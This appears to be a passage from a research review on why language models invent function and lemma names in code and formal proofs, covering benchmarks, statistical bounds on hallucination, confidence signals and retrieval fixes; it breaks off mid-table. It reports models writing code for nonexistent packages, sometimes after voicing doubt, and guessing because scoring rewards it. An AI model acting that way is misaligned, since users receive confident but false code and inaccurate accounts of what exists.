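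The newest of the three benchmarks, *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), contains 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral examinations. GPT-5.5 did best, but it proved only 16 per cent of the textbook theorems and 5 per cent of the examination theorems in eight attempts.

Pu and colleagues randomly sampled failures from three models and found two main causes, wrong names and unfinished proofs. Together, these caused 80 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's sampled failures on undergraduate problems and 78 on doctoral ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 82 and 62. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on doctoral problems were mostly unfinished proofs, which accounted for 80 of them.

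Their category for wrong names is also broader than invention. It includes lemmas that exist but whose namespace the model forgot to open.

One of their examples shows that a model can get a name wrong even when the correct one is in its prompt. The task was to prove that a function is harmonic, and the theorem's statement used Mathlib's term `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOnNhd`. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 copied the statement but then wrote `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOn` in the proof, which does not exist. Mathlib does have `ContinuousOn` and `DifferentiableOn`, so the shorter name fits a familiar pattern.

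Pu and colleagues also asked three models to prove the same theorems in ordinary language, and had GPT-5.5 grade the answers. GLM-5.1 wrote fully correct proofs for 90 of the 100 undergraduate theorems, but in Lean it proved only one of them in 32 attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 85 fully correct proofs in ordinary language and proved seven of the theorems in Lean. The ordinary-language scores may be somewhat generous because a language model did the grading, but the gap between them and the Lean scores is too wide for that to matter much.

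In all three benchmarks, models were capable of far more mathematics than they could express in Lean. Wrong names are a large part of the reason, but the evidence doesn't support a single figure for their share. The 47 per cent in *Construction-Verification* comes closest to counting invented names alone, but it covers only one model, which is now nearly two years old.

### Isabelle and Rocq

Most published error counts concern Lean, but other proof assistants have the same problem of exact names. Two of the best known are Isabelle and Rocq, which was called Coq until recently. The fact that x · y = y · x has a different name in each of their main libraries:

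| Library | Name |
|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean) | `mul_comm` |
| Isabelle's main library | `mult.commute` |
| Rocq's standard library, for natural numbers | `Nat.mul_comm` |
| Mathematical Components (Rocq), for natural numbers | `mulnC` |

Mathematical Components, a large library for Rocq, shortens common properties to single letters, with `C` for commutativity and `A` for associativity. In `mulnC`, the `n` stands for the natural numbers. Someone who knows these conventions can work out many of the library's names, but a person familiar only with Mathlib would be unlikely to guess them.

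A model that has learned several of these libraries could also confuse their names, just as models writing in little-used programming languages borrow functions from better-known ones. This seems especially likely in Rocq, where the same fact has very different names in two of its libraries. It is unclear how often this happens.

Isabelle users may type fewer names from memory because they can use Sledgehammer, a tool that searches the library for useful facts and suggests a proof that cites them. If a model invented fewer lemmas in Isabelle than in Lean, the cause could therefore be Sledgehammer or a style of proof that cites fewer lemmas, rather than better knowledge of the library.

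### True lemmas that the library lacks

An invented function does nothing until someone writes it, but an invented lemma can already be true. The name `convexHull_eq_sInter` suggests a definite statement:

```lean
convexHull 𝕜 s = ⋂₀ {t | s ⊆ t ∧ Convex 𝕜 t}
```

The symbol ⋂₀ denotes the intersection of all the sets in a collection, here the convex sets t that contain s. The statement is correct and follows quickly from `mem_convexHull_iff`, a lemma that Mathlib does have. By that lemma, a point belongs to the convex hull exactly when it belongs to every convex set containing s, and those sets are the members of the collection. Mathlib lacks this version only because its contributors chose to state the fact in the indexed form.

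Mathlib contributors sometimes remove true lemmas. When Morrison tidied up the names about injective functions, one rule was to drop one-way lemmas that a two-way version could replace. A one-way lemma might state that f(a) = f(b) implies a = b, while the two-way version adds that a = b implies f(a) = f(b). If a model cites the removed lemma, the proof fails even though the lemma is true, because the library now includes that fact only as part of the two-way version.

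A model that invents a lemma name can fix the mistake without finding the right name, by stating the lemma itself and proving it before using it. Models did not often do this in *FATE*. When problems introduced new mathematical definitions, DeepSeek-R1 seldom wrote general lemmas about them, even though the library could not have contained any.

The repair works only if the statement is true, and a false statement can have an equally natural name. By the usual pattern, `convexHull_inter` would state that the convex hull of an intersection is the intersection of the convex hulls. This is false for the sets {0, 2} and {1}. Their intersection is empty, and so is its hull, but their hulls are the interval from 0 to 2 and the point 1, which overlap. Lean would report a missing lemma as unknown in the same words whether its statement is true or false, so the error message does not show whether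 the lemma could be proved and added to Mathlib.

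## The statistical argument that rare facts force errors

A language model that predicts its training text well may have to get some rare facts wrong, however it works internally. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved a version of this for models that generate text freely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that answer questions. Both results start from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

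### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone records 10,000 calls to a library from public programs, and 900 of them are to functions that appear only once in the record. The method estimates how likely the next call is to use a function that does not appear there at all. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

missing mass ≈ singletons / observations = 900 / 10,000 = 9 per cent.

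A *singleton* is an item that appears exactly once in the data, and the *missing mass* is the probability that the next item does not appear in the data.

To see why this works, we can remove each call in turn and check whether the other 9,999 include the same function. The function is missing from the others only when the call is a singleton, which is true of 900 calls. Since 9 per cent of the calls would have been new to the rest of the record, about 9 per cent of further calls should be new too.

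Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee on the accuracy of this estimate that holds for any pattern of use. With 95 per cent confidence, an estimate from 10,000 calls is within about 5 percentage points of the truth, and one from a million calls is within about half a point. The error is usually smaller because the guarantee covers the worst case.

The guarantee assumes that the calls are independent, but programmers copy each other's code. If someone duplicated every file in the sample, no function would appear exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero, although the next program would be just as likely to call something new. Removing copied projects before counting would be safer.

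The 9 per cent is a total for all the unseen functions, weighted by how often programmers call them, not the error rate for any one function. A model that got every function in the record right and every other function wrong would fail on about 9 per cent of calls. The figure also isn't the error rate on the 900 singletons, because the model has seen each of those once and may have learned some of them. It can't be compared with GPT-4o's failure rate of about 60 per cent on rare cloud functions either, because CloudAPIBench tests those functions far more often than programmers call them.

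### From unseen functions to invented names

The missing mass describes what programmers will do, and all their calls are to real functions. To turn it into an error rate for a model, Kalai and Vempala consider a large set of plausible statements, some true and some false, and make four main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent, and each contains at most one of these statements, which is always true.
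- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- The facts are *arbitrary*. Given the training data, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true.
- The model is close to *calibrated*, which means that its probabilities agree with how often things happen. If one groups together the statements that the model writes with a certain probability, their average probability in the source of the training text should be the same.

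What a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday is an arbitrary fact. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a *systematic* fact, because anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can work it out without having seen it before. The bound covers only arbitrary facts. With at least 99 per cent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents.

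In the library example, about 9 per cent of future calls will be to functions missing from the training data, so a calibrated model must assign about 9 per cent of its probability to names missing from that data. But it can't distinguish the real names from the invented ones. If only one in 10,000 of these names is real, nearly all of that 9 per cent goes to invented names.

The first of these steps needs some care because a group of equally probable names may include both seen and unseen ones, and averaging over the group can move probability between the two. Much of the formal proof shows that this effect is small when unseen names vastly outnumber seen ones.

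A model could avoid every error by repeating only what it had read, but training would penalise it for giving no probability to calls that make up 9 per cent of real use. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model's probabilities for a group of likely answers are too high or too low overall, multiplying them all by a constant would reduce the training loss. A model that has finished training should therefore have little error of this kind left.

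In general, no one can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it sees and makes random guesses only at the singleton rate. This model would be useless for writing, but it hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

### Questions with one right answer

People usually give a code model a comment or a half-written program to continue, which the first bound leaves out. In the 2025 version, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. A training example gives either that answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answer exactly once. With at least 99 per cent probability,

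error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and δ is the miscalibration. For a birthday, E is 364. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong.

The proof relates writing answers to a simpler task, telling valid answers from invalid ones. In a test of this task, half the answers are valid and half are random errors. The language model is used as a classifier that accepts any answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test.

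If the training data never answer a prompt, the model's behaviour can't depend on the correct answer. We can therefore treat that answer as if it were chosen at random after training, so the model will be wrong half the time on average when it judges whether an answer to such a prompt is correct. The minimum error rate for generating answers is about twice the error rate for judging them, so it is about equal to the missing mass (the share of prompts that the training data never answer), which the singleton rate estimates.

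The two bounds also measure calibration differently. The first compares the model with its source at every level of probability. The 2025 bound uses δ, which compares them only at the cut-off 1/E. That test is easier for a model to pass, but the 2025 bound needs far more data before it guarantees anything. The table gives the minimum error rate, in per cent, for a singleton rate of 9 per cent, assuming perfect calibration and an unlimited supply of plausible wrong names.

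| Training examples | Kalai and Vempala | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 8.3 | no guarantee |
| 100 million | 8.9 | 7.5 |

For the record of 10,000 calls, then, 9 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the minimum, but the theorems themselves guarantee much less.

Letting a calibrated model answer "I don't know" changes little, because it gives that answer only as often as the training text does. Programmers rarely publish code in which they describe a task in a comment and then, where the function call should be, admit that they don't know the function's name. A model that imitates public code well will rarely write such an admission either.

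### Models that are not calibrated

The bounds subtract miscalibration, so they are weaker for a badly calibrated model. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements missing from its training data. They show that, under the same assumptions about arbitrary and scarce facts, an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

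At most K statements are true, and all the unseen ones are equally likely to be among them. The chance that any given unseen statement the model might write is true is therefore at most K divided by the number of unseen statements.

They also bound the rate. If a library has 1,000 real functions and there are a million plausible names that the training data never contained, then with 95 per cent confidence, at least 98 per cent of the probability that a model gives to unseen names goes to invented ones. Collecting more training data does not weaken this result, whereas one of Kalai and Vempala's weaker bounds had left open that enough data could bring hallucinations down to zero.

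Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models, which choose each word based on the previous one to six words. They trained these models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked a human judge and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. This is weak evidence about function names, because the test was small and a text can pass as a review even if nothing in it is true.

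### Simulations with chosen singleton rates

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the first bound by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. These models generate new records by joining pieces of real ones, much as a code model can build a name from familiar words.

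As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65 per cent of the facts were singletons. Partway through training, they began repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. Hallucinations fell by about 40 per cent. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have improved without the repetition. They explain that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, which leaves less probability for doubtful ones.

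The result is hard to apply to code because it depended on the timing of the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, which have the same general design as most code models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. Even if repetition did reduce invented names, the model might make other errors by writing more calls to popular functions that don't suit the task.

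### Names that convention can reveal

Library names only partly fit the assumption that facts are arbitrary, because a model can guess some of them from a description of the task. An unseen name that follows the library's conventions is much more likely to be real than a random string of words.

Kalai and Vempala allow for some unseen statements being more likely than others by multiplying the term for facts and falsehoods by a factor r, the probability of the most likely unseen statement divided by the average. If a naming convention makes one candidate a thousand times as likely as the average, there must be a thousand times as many falsehoods for the bound to give the same guarantee.

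That term is already large for a library. With a singleton rate of 9 per cent and r equal to 1, the bound rises above zero only if there are more than about 3,300 plausible invented names for every real function. It's easy to generate that many strings, but it is less clear that so many would be plausible to a model that has learned the library's style. The 2025 bound requires fewer plausible names. With only 50 wrong ones per task, the corresponding term would subtract 4 percentage points. But this bound also assumes that the correct answer is random, whereas a naming convention gives a reason to prefer some answers.

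*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the theory for partly predictable facts. It separates unseen statements into a large arbitrary group and a smaller group of good candidates that each have a moderate chance of being true. If a model writes candidates that are true with average probability γ, it should produce γ/(1 − γ) correct statements for each false one.

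This also applies to library names, though Uzunoglu and colleagues studied scientific discoveries. Suppose a model gives 9 per cent of its probability to unseen names, all of them following the library's conventions, and 40 per cent of those names exist. It would write a correct unseen name 3.6 per cent of the time and an invented one 5.4 per cent of the time. Stronger conventions would improve the ratio, but as long as some conventional names don't exist, the model can't make correct guesses without also making wrong ones.

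Their experiments used real scientific data. In one, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to propose the exact material. The researchers varied, from none to all, the share of training examples that were singletons, meaning that their combination of elements appeared only once. They tested the models on materials added to the database after the training snapshot. With 16 attempts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 per cent of the new materials after training with no singletons and 27.8 per cent after training with only singletons.

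On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, correct and false answers both became more common as the singleton rate rose. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration got worse at high singleton rates and the increase in discoveries disappeared. Both results fit the theory. But the researchers chose the singleton rates themselves and applied them only to the last stages of training, so the experiments don't show how common singletons are in the text a model first learns from.

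Medical codes may be more arbitrary than function names, since each is a number that barely describes its concept. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* found that a few invented codes recurred often, while many others appeared only a few times each. Blind guessing would explain the rare codes but not the frequent ones.

### Functions seen more than once

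The bounds also barely apply to functions that appear several times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala make this point about article titles, which models often invent. A title usually appears in many places, such as other papers' references and its authors' web pages, so few titles should be singletons. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, and suggest that it may instead lack the capacity to store so many.

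The same is largely true of functions. A public function usually appears in its own definition and in the library's documentation, and often in copies of both, even if hardly anyone calls it. The theorems therefore can't explain why models fail on a function they have seen five times. Their minimum error rate is low enough to hold even for an ideal learner that remembers everything after one exposure, but small models in experiments needed tens or hundreds of exposures. That difference alone can put actual error rates on rare functions far above the minimum.

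### Lists and abstention

Both bounds concern a model that relies only on its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not rule out such a system because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

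These errors are easier to avoid for library names than for most facts, because a program can search a library's list of symbols. No complete list exists for facts such as what people had for lunch. The proofs depend on the model being unable to tell unseen real names from invented ones, and searching the list makes it possible to tell them apart.

A model could also leave the call blank when it is unsure. Developers can train it to do this after it has learned from public text, although common tests reward guessing. Developers could also let the model guess and then correct it. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucinations without stopping a model from producing new statements. Lean gives this kind of feedback whenever it rejects an unknown lemma.

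### Singleton rates for real libraries

None of the papers on these bounds computes a singleton rate for API calls or lemma citations. CloudAPIBench's published results don't provide one either, because they group all functions with 0 to 10 occurrences together.

The singleton rate can't be high for a heavily used library of fixed size, because the number of singletons never exceeds the number of functions. A library with 5,000 functions and 10 million recorded calls has a singleton rate of at most 0.05 per cent. The minimum error rate over all calls is then close to zero, even if a model gets nearly every obscure function wrong. An average over all the libraries in a training set would hide differences between them, but Kalai and Vempala show that their bound also holds for each type of fact separately, so one could calculate it for each library.

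Earlier counts allow a very rough estimate for Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino classed 29 per cent of theorems as single-use. If the same share held for all 308,129 declarations in Li and colleagues' snapshot, about 89,000 would be singletons, and they would account for 4 per cent of the 2.2 million citations visible in the source.

The estimate combines two snapshots with different counting rules, and Asher and Pellegrino included references that never appear in the source text. The estimate also leaves out each lemma's own definition, documentation, and other projects. A lemma that only one proof cites already appears twice in Mathlib's source, once in its definition and once in that proof, so it would not be a singleton if every appearance counted. Many lemmas that nothing cites would be singletons instead, because their names appear only in their own definitions.

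## What the model's uncertainty shows, and why it answers anyway

A model that leaves a call blank when it is unsure of the name first needs some sign that it is unsure. The simplest one is the probability it gives to each token it writes. Jain and colleagues turned these probabilities into a confidence score for every call in CloudAPIBench:

confidence = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities the model gave to the k tokens of the function's name. A name is therefore only as certain as its least certain token.

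### The least certain token

Most tokens in a long name are easy to predict from the ones before them, so they are weak evidence of whether the name exists. The probabilities in this table are made up. The first name is correct, but the second is invented. The real function ends in `_progress`.

| Name | Probability of each token | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_user_to_group` | 0.85, 0.82, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
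| `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_status` | 0.97, 0.93, 0.98, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

The two means are equal because four high-probability tokens offset the low-probability guess at the end of the invented name. In a longer name, the guess lowers the mean even less. One token at 0.35 and nine at 0.97 have a mean of 0.91. Multiplying the probabilities makes a long name look doubtful even when every token was likely, since ten tokens at 0.95 multiply to 0.60. Using the lowest token probability avoids both problems.

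Jain and colleagues left the arguments out of the score. A programmer can give a storage folder almost any name, so a low probability for that name doesn't suggest a mistake.

Their graph shows a strong positive correlation between confidence and valid calls in several code models. In a later experiment, they flagged a call if its name was missing from their list of real functions or its confidence was below 0.8, so they could show the model documentation only when it seemed to need it. They flagged GPT-4o on 7 of the 205 common tasks and 135 of the 267 rare ones, and CodeGemma-7B on 43 of the common tasks and 198 of the rare ones.

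The checks missed some errors. At least 29 of GPT-4o's 164 invalid calls to rare functions passed both checks. Those calls used names on the list, so the model had called a real function with the wrong arguments or for the wrong job. The checks also flagged some valid calls. DeepSeekCoder-33B made 20 invalid calls on the common tasks but received 42 flags, so at least 22 of the flagged calls were valid.

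### Confident inventions and doubtful correct names

A model can be confident in invented names too, because they tend to follow naming conventions. After the comment "Get deployment status", a model might assign a probability above 0.9 to every token of `get_deployment_status`, whether or not the library has that function. The risk should be greatest in libraries with strict conventions, such as Mathlib, where every part of `convexHull_eq_sInter` is common.

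Jain and colleagues don't report how many invented names the model produced with high confidence. Readers can't work out the number from the flag counts either, because the list catches an invented name however confident the model was.

A model can also have low confidence in a correct name when several names would work. In Amazon's storage library, both `upload_file` and `put_object` can store a file. If a model gives 0.50 to `upload` and 0.45 to `put`, its confidence in either name can't exceed 0.50, although it may have learned both functions well.

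The link between probability and accuracy can also change during training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they want. So a cut-off that suited a code model in 2024 may not suit a current chat model.

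### Familiar and unfamiliar names inside a model

Researchers can also examine the internal activity that leads to these probabilities. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list x as a sum,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a fixed pattern, or *feature*, each a is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the a values to zero. Only a few features are then active at once, and people can often recognise what each one responds to.

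In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names.

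Across all four subjects, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", but not on "Michael Jordan" or "Yellow Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's answers by adding a multiple of a feature to its internal activity. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

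The features seem to work partly by controlling recall. Some components copy facts from a name to the place where the answer begins, and they take less from the name when the "unknown" feature is strong. This happened even with famous names.

The signal had much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A different feature, also active on phrases such as "His condition was not disclosed", predicted wrong answers moderately well. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank them correctly 73.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

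Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline questions by default. Features that promote an apology for not knowing are active in any chat, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model names the sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Strengthening the "known answer" features makes it name a sport for Batkin too, apparently at random.

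The suppression can happen even when the model does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active because his name was familiar. These features are probably only part of the mechanism, since it took unusually strong changes to produce these effects.

A similar error could explain some invented function names. A request about `boto3`, Amazon's widely used Python library, may need an obscure function, but the model's familiarity with the library might still suppress its default refusal. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used function or lemma names.

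As in most of the earlier fact experiments, the questions about players and songs already contain the name, so the model can react to it before answering. When a model writes a function call, a feature that responds to unfamiliar names can activate only after the model has written at least part of the name. That might be too late to prevent the invention, though the signal could still help a program that checks the call afterwards.

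### Correctness signals in code models

Other researchers have looked for signs of wrong code in general. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) first trained simple probes on one set of Python problems and tested them on another.

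The layers and tokens that worked best differed between models. In DeepSeek Coder, activity at the last token worked well in almost any layer. In Magicoder, activity at that token worked 40 per cent better in the last layer than in the first. Vu and colleagues therefore built a probe that learns which layers and tokens to use. It predicted security problems up to 18 per cent more accurately than the best earlier method that used internal activity.

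The probes predict whether code compiles, passes its tests and is secure. An invented function can stop code from compiling or make it fail its tests, but so can many other mistakes, and the probes don't distinguish between them.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that reliably predict incorrect code. Using such features to correct the code fixed some programs but broke others that had been right. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that, in general text, probes detected hallucinations but altering the model's activity along the same lines did not correct them. Even a reliable sign that a name is invented would therefore not necessarily help a model find the right one, as one would expect if the model never learned the right name.

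Probes may also learn patterns specific to one dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several on question answering and found they did little better than chance on a dataset they had not been trained on. A probe for invented names would need testing on libraries that were not in its training data.

*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect hallucinated code, has examples suited to such a test. For some of them, the language model Claude Sonnet replaced the method name in a piece of code with a plausible invented one and changed nothing else. A detector that can distinguish the two versions must be responding to the name. However, the model under test might give Claude's invented names a lower probability than names it invents itself, which would make them easier to detect than real mistakes.

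Of these signals, token confidence has the most direct evidence for function names, but Jain and colleagues measured it only on Python cloud libraries. Neither Vu and colleagues nor Tahimic and Cheng tested function or lemma names separately.

### Why models guess

The next thing a half-finished line of code needs is often a name, and public code contains few examples of how to say that the name is unknown. Programmers do leave gaps, with a `TODO` comment in Python or with Lean's keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof and issue a warning. But these usually mark unfinished work rather than a name the programmer didn't know.

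The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on the chat format, so code completion may also bypass it. Without that format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". An editor that sends a model plain code to continue might get a guess where a chat assistant would express doubt.

Tests also discourage models from leaving blanks. CloudAPIBench instructed chat models to complete the call and write nothing else, and a blank would have counted as a failure, like an invented name. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason models keep guessing after their initial training. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

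"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and gets credit only if the repaired program passes its tests. Benchmarks that allow several attempts reward guessing even more. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the right name, 16 attempts would find it 81 per cent of the time.

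Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions should state a confidence target t. A wrong answer would then cost t/(1 − t) points, and a guess would earn on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 40 per cent chance of naming the right function would then lose 1.4 points on average by guessing, so it should leave the call blank. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main tests still rewarded guessing.

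Scoring can't be the whole explanation. StarCoder2-15B is a base model, trained to predict code but not trained further as an assistant, and it still called nonexistent functions in more than half of its failures on rare functions. The scoring argument explains why later training might fail to remove this behavior, but it doesn't show how much of it is due to test scores.

The right penalty also depends on what a wrong guess leads to. A wrong lemma name in Lean usually causes one failed compilation, and the model can then try again, so a low confidence target makes sense. A wrong package name could lead someone to install an attacker's code, so the target should be much higher. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match every penalty to the real harm, and suggest that even a somewhat arbitrary target would work if the instructions state it.

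### Requests for things that do not exist

In September 2026, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 impossible requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models to measure how often the models would decline. The models declined in 31 per cent of their responses and wrote code with no basis in reality in 54 per cent. In the rest, they responded sensibly without declining, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

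Some requests were impossible in theory, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible packages, functions or settings that did not exist. The table gives the percentage of responses that went along with the request.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
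|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognising nonexistent names. Textbooks explain why some problems have no solution, but people rarely write that a particular package doesn't exist. A model would have to infer this from never having encountered the name, but real packages can also be unfamiliar to it.

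Ten of the twelve requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages, including the one described earlier, each fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. The models accepted misspellings of real packages far less often, 14 per cent of the time. A misspelling resembles a familiar name, which the model can compare it with.

The wording of the request also mattered. Models went along with 64 per cent of the impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, compared with 43 per cent of those from someone learning the language. The tasks differed between wordings, but the order stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues controlled for the type of request. Asking a coding assistant a question instead of giving it an instruction might therefore make it more likely to point out a problem.

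Of the hallucinated responses, 19 per cent contained a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still included the code. The share was 29 per cent for the three models that hallucinated least and 4 per cent for the two oldest. These figures are approximate, because the language model that sorted the responses matched human labels for these warnings only 67 per cent of the time. They still suggest that some models can express a relevant doubt without acting on it. A coding tool could look for such warnings and stop before running the code.

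The models were not too cautious, since they declined only one of 1,547 requests that had a real solution. All 17 have public weights, however, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

A request can also ask for something the library lacks without containing an invented name. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can recognise this. Each prompt contained a request and descriptions of three functions, and the model had to decide whether the functions could fulfil all, part or none of the request. Most of the functions came from a private library or from reworded versions of public ones, so that the models could not rely on memory.

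Three small or older models, including GPT-3.5, scored between 31.2 and 36.9 per cent without special training, while random choice would score about 33 per cent. Training on automatically generated examples raised the best score to 46.7 per cent, but a program that always answered "none" would have scored 48 per cent, because that was the right answer for 492 of the 1,016 prompts. Current models may well do better, but the result shows that a model can be given the relevant documentation and still not recognise that the library lacks a function.

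### What abstaining costs

Kim and colleagues also let their models decide which requests to pass on to a code generator. With a stricter cut-off, the generator answered fewer requests, but a larger share of its answers worked. Some refusals were unnecessary, because the generator could sometimes write correct code from memory even when the prompt lacked the right function.

A model can also deliberate so long that it never answers. MiniMax-M3 hallucinated least of the 17 models in Dasu and colleagues' study, on 23 per cent of the impossible requests. But it used up its whole output allowance without answering 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 of the 91 that had a solution. With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of the 28.

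The CloudAPIBench flags give a rough idea of how many correct function calls a model would lose by leaving flagged calls blank. If DeepSeekCoder-33B had done this on the common tasks, it would have withheld at least 22 correct calls to avoid at most 20 wrong ones. On the rare tasks, it would have left 159 calls blank. The list should catch all of the roughly 93 rare calls that named functions that don't exist, so the model would have avoided at least that many wrong calls and lost at most about 66 correct ones.

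## Supplying the right name and checking the written one

When a call is doubtful, a coding tool can look up the function and let the model try again instead of leaving the call blank. Experiments with such lookups also test the explanation for invented names. If models fail on rare functions because training gave them too little information, supplying it should help most with those functions and close much of the gap between rare and common ones.

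### The draft, the search and the second draft

Jain and colleagues tried this on CloudAPIBench with a loop of four steps:

1. The model reads the task and writes a first call, which may be wrong.
2. A program strips that call down to its key words and uses them as a search query.
3. The search compares the query with an index of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud functions and returns the documentation of the closest match.
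4. The program puts this documentation above the task, and the model writes the call again.

This is a form of *documentation retrieval*, which means finding a library's documentation and placing it in the prompt. The search used BM25, a standard method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. An invented name can be a useful query because it often contains some of the right words.

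To find out which information StarCoder2-3B lacked, the researchers first gave it varying amounts of documentation, always for the correct function.

| Added to the prompt | Average length (tokens) | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80 |
| Name | 36 | 52.73 |
| Description | 79 | 53.22 |
| Name and arguments | 53 | 86.82 |
| Name, arguments and description | 95 | 87.14 |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75 |

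Supplying the name alone produced 68 more valid calls on the 622 tasks, and adding the arguments produced another 212, so the model was usually missing more than the name.

This can be consistent with the earlier finding that nonexistent functions caused more than half of the failures on rare tasks, because the researchers put each failed call into a single category. If a call names a function that does not exist, nobody can check whether the model would have known the real function's arguments. The table suggests that it often would not have, so supplying the name in the prompt probably changes many of the failures from invented names to wrong arguments.

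The model failed on 70 tasks even with the full documentation in its prompt. It has only 3 billion weights, and a larger model might use the documentation better.

### A search that is wrong half the time

A real search sometimes returns the wrong page. To measure the effect, Jain and colleagues made their search return one page, which was correct half the time. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage of valid calls.

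| Documentation supplied | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
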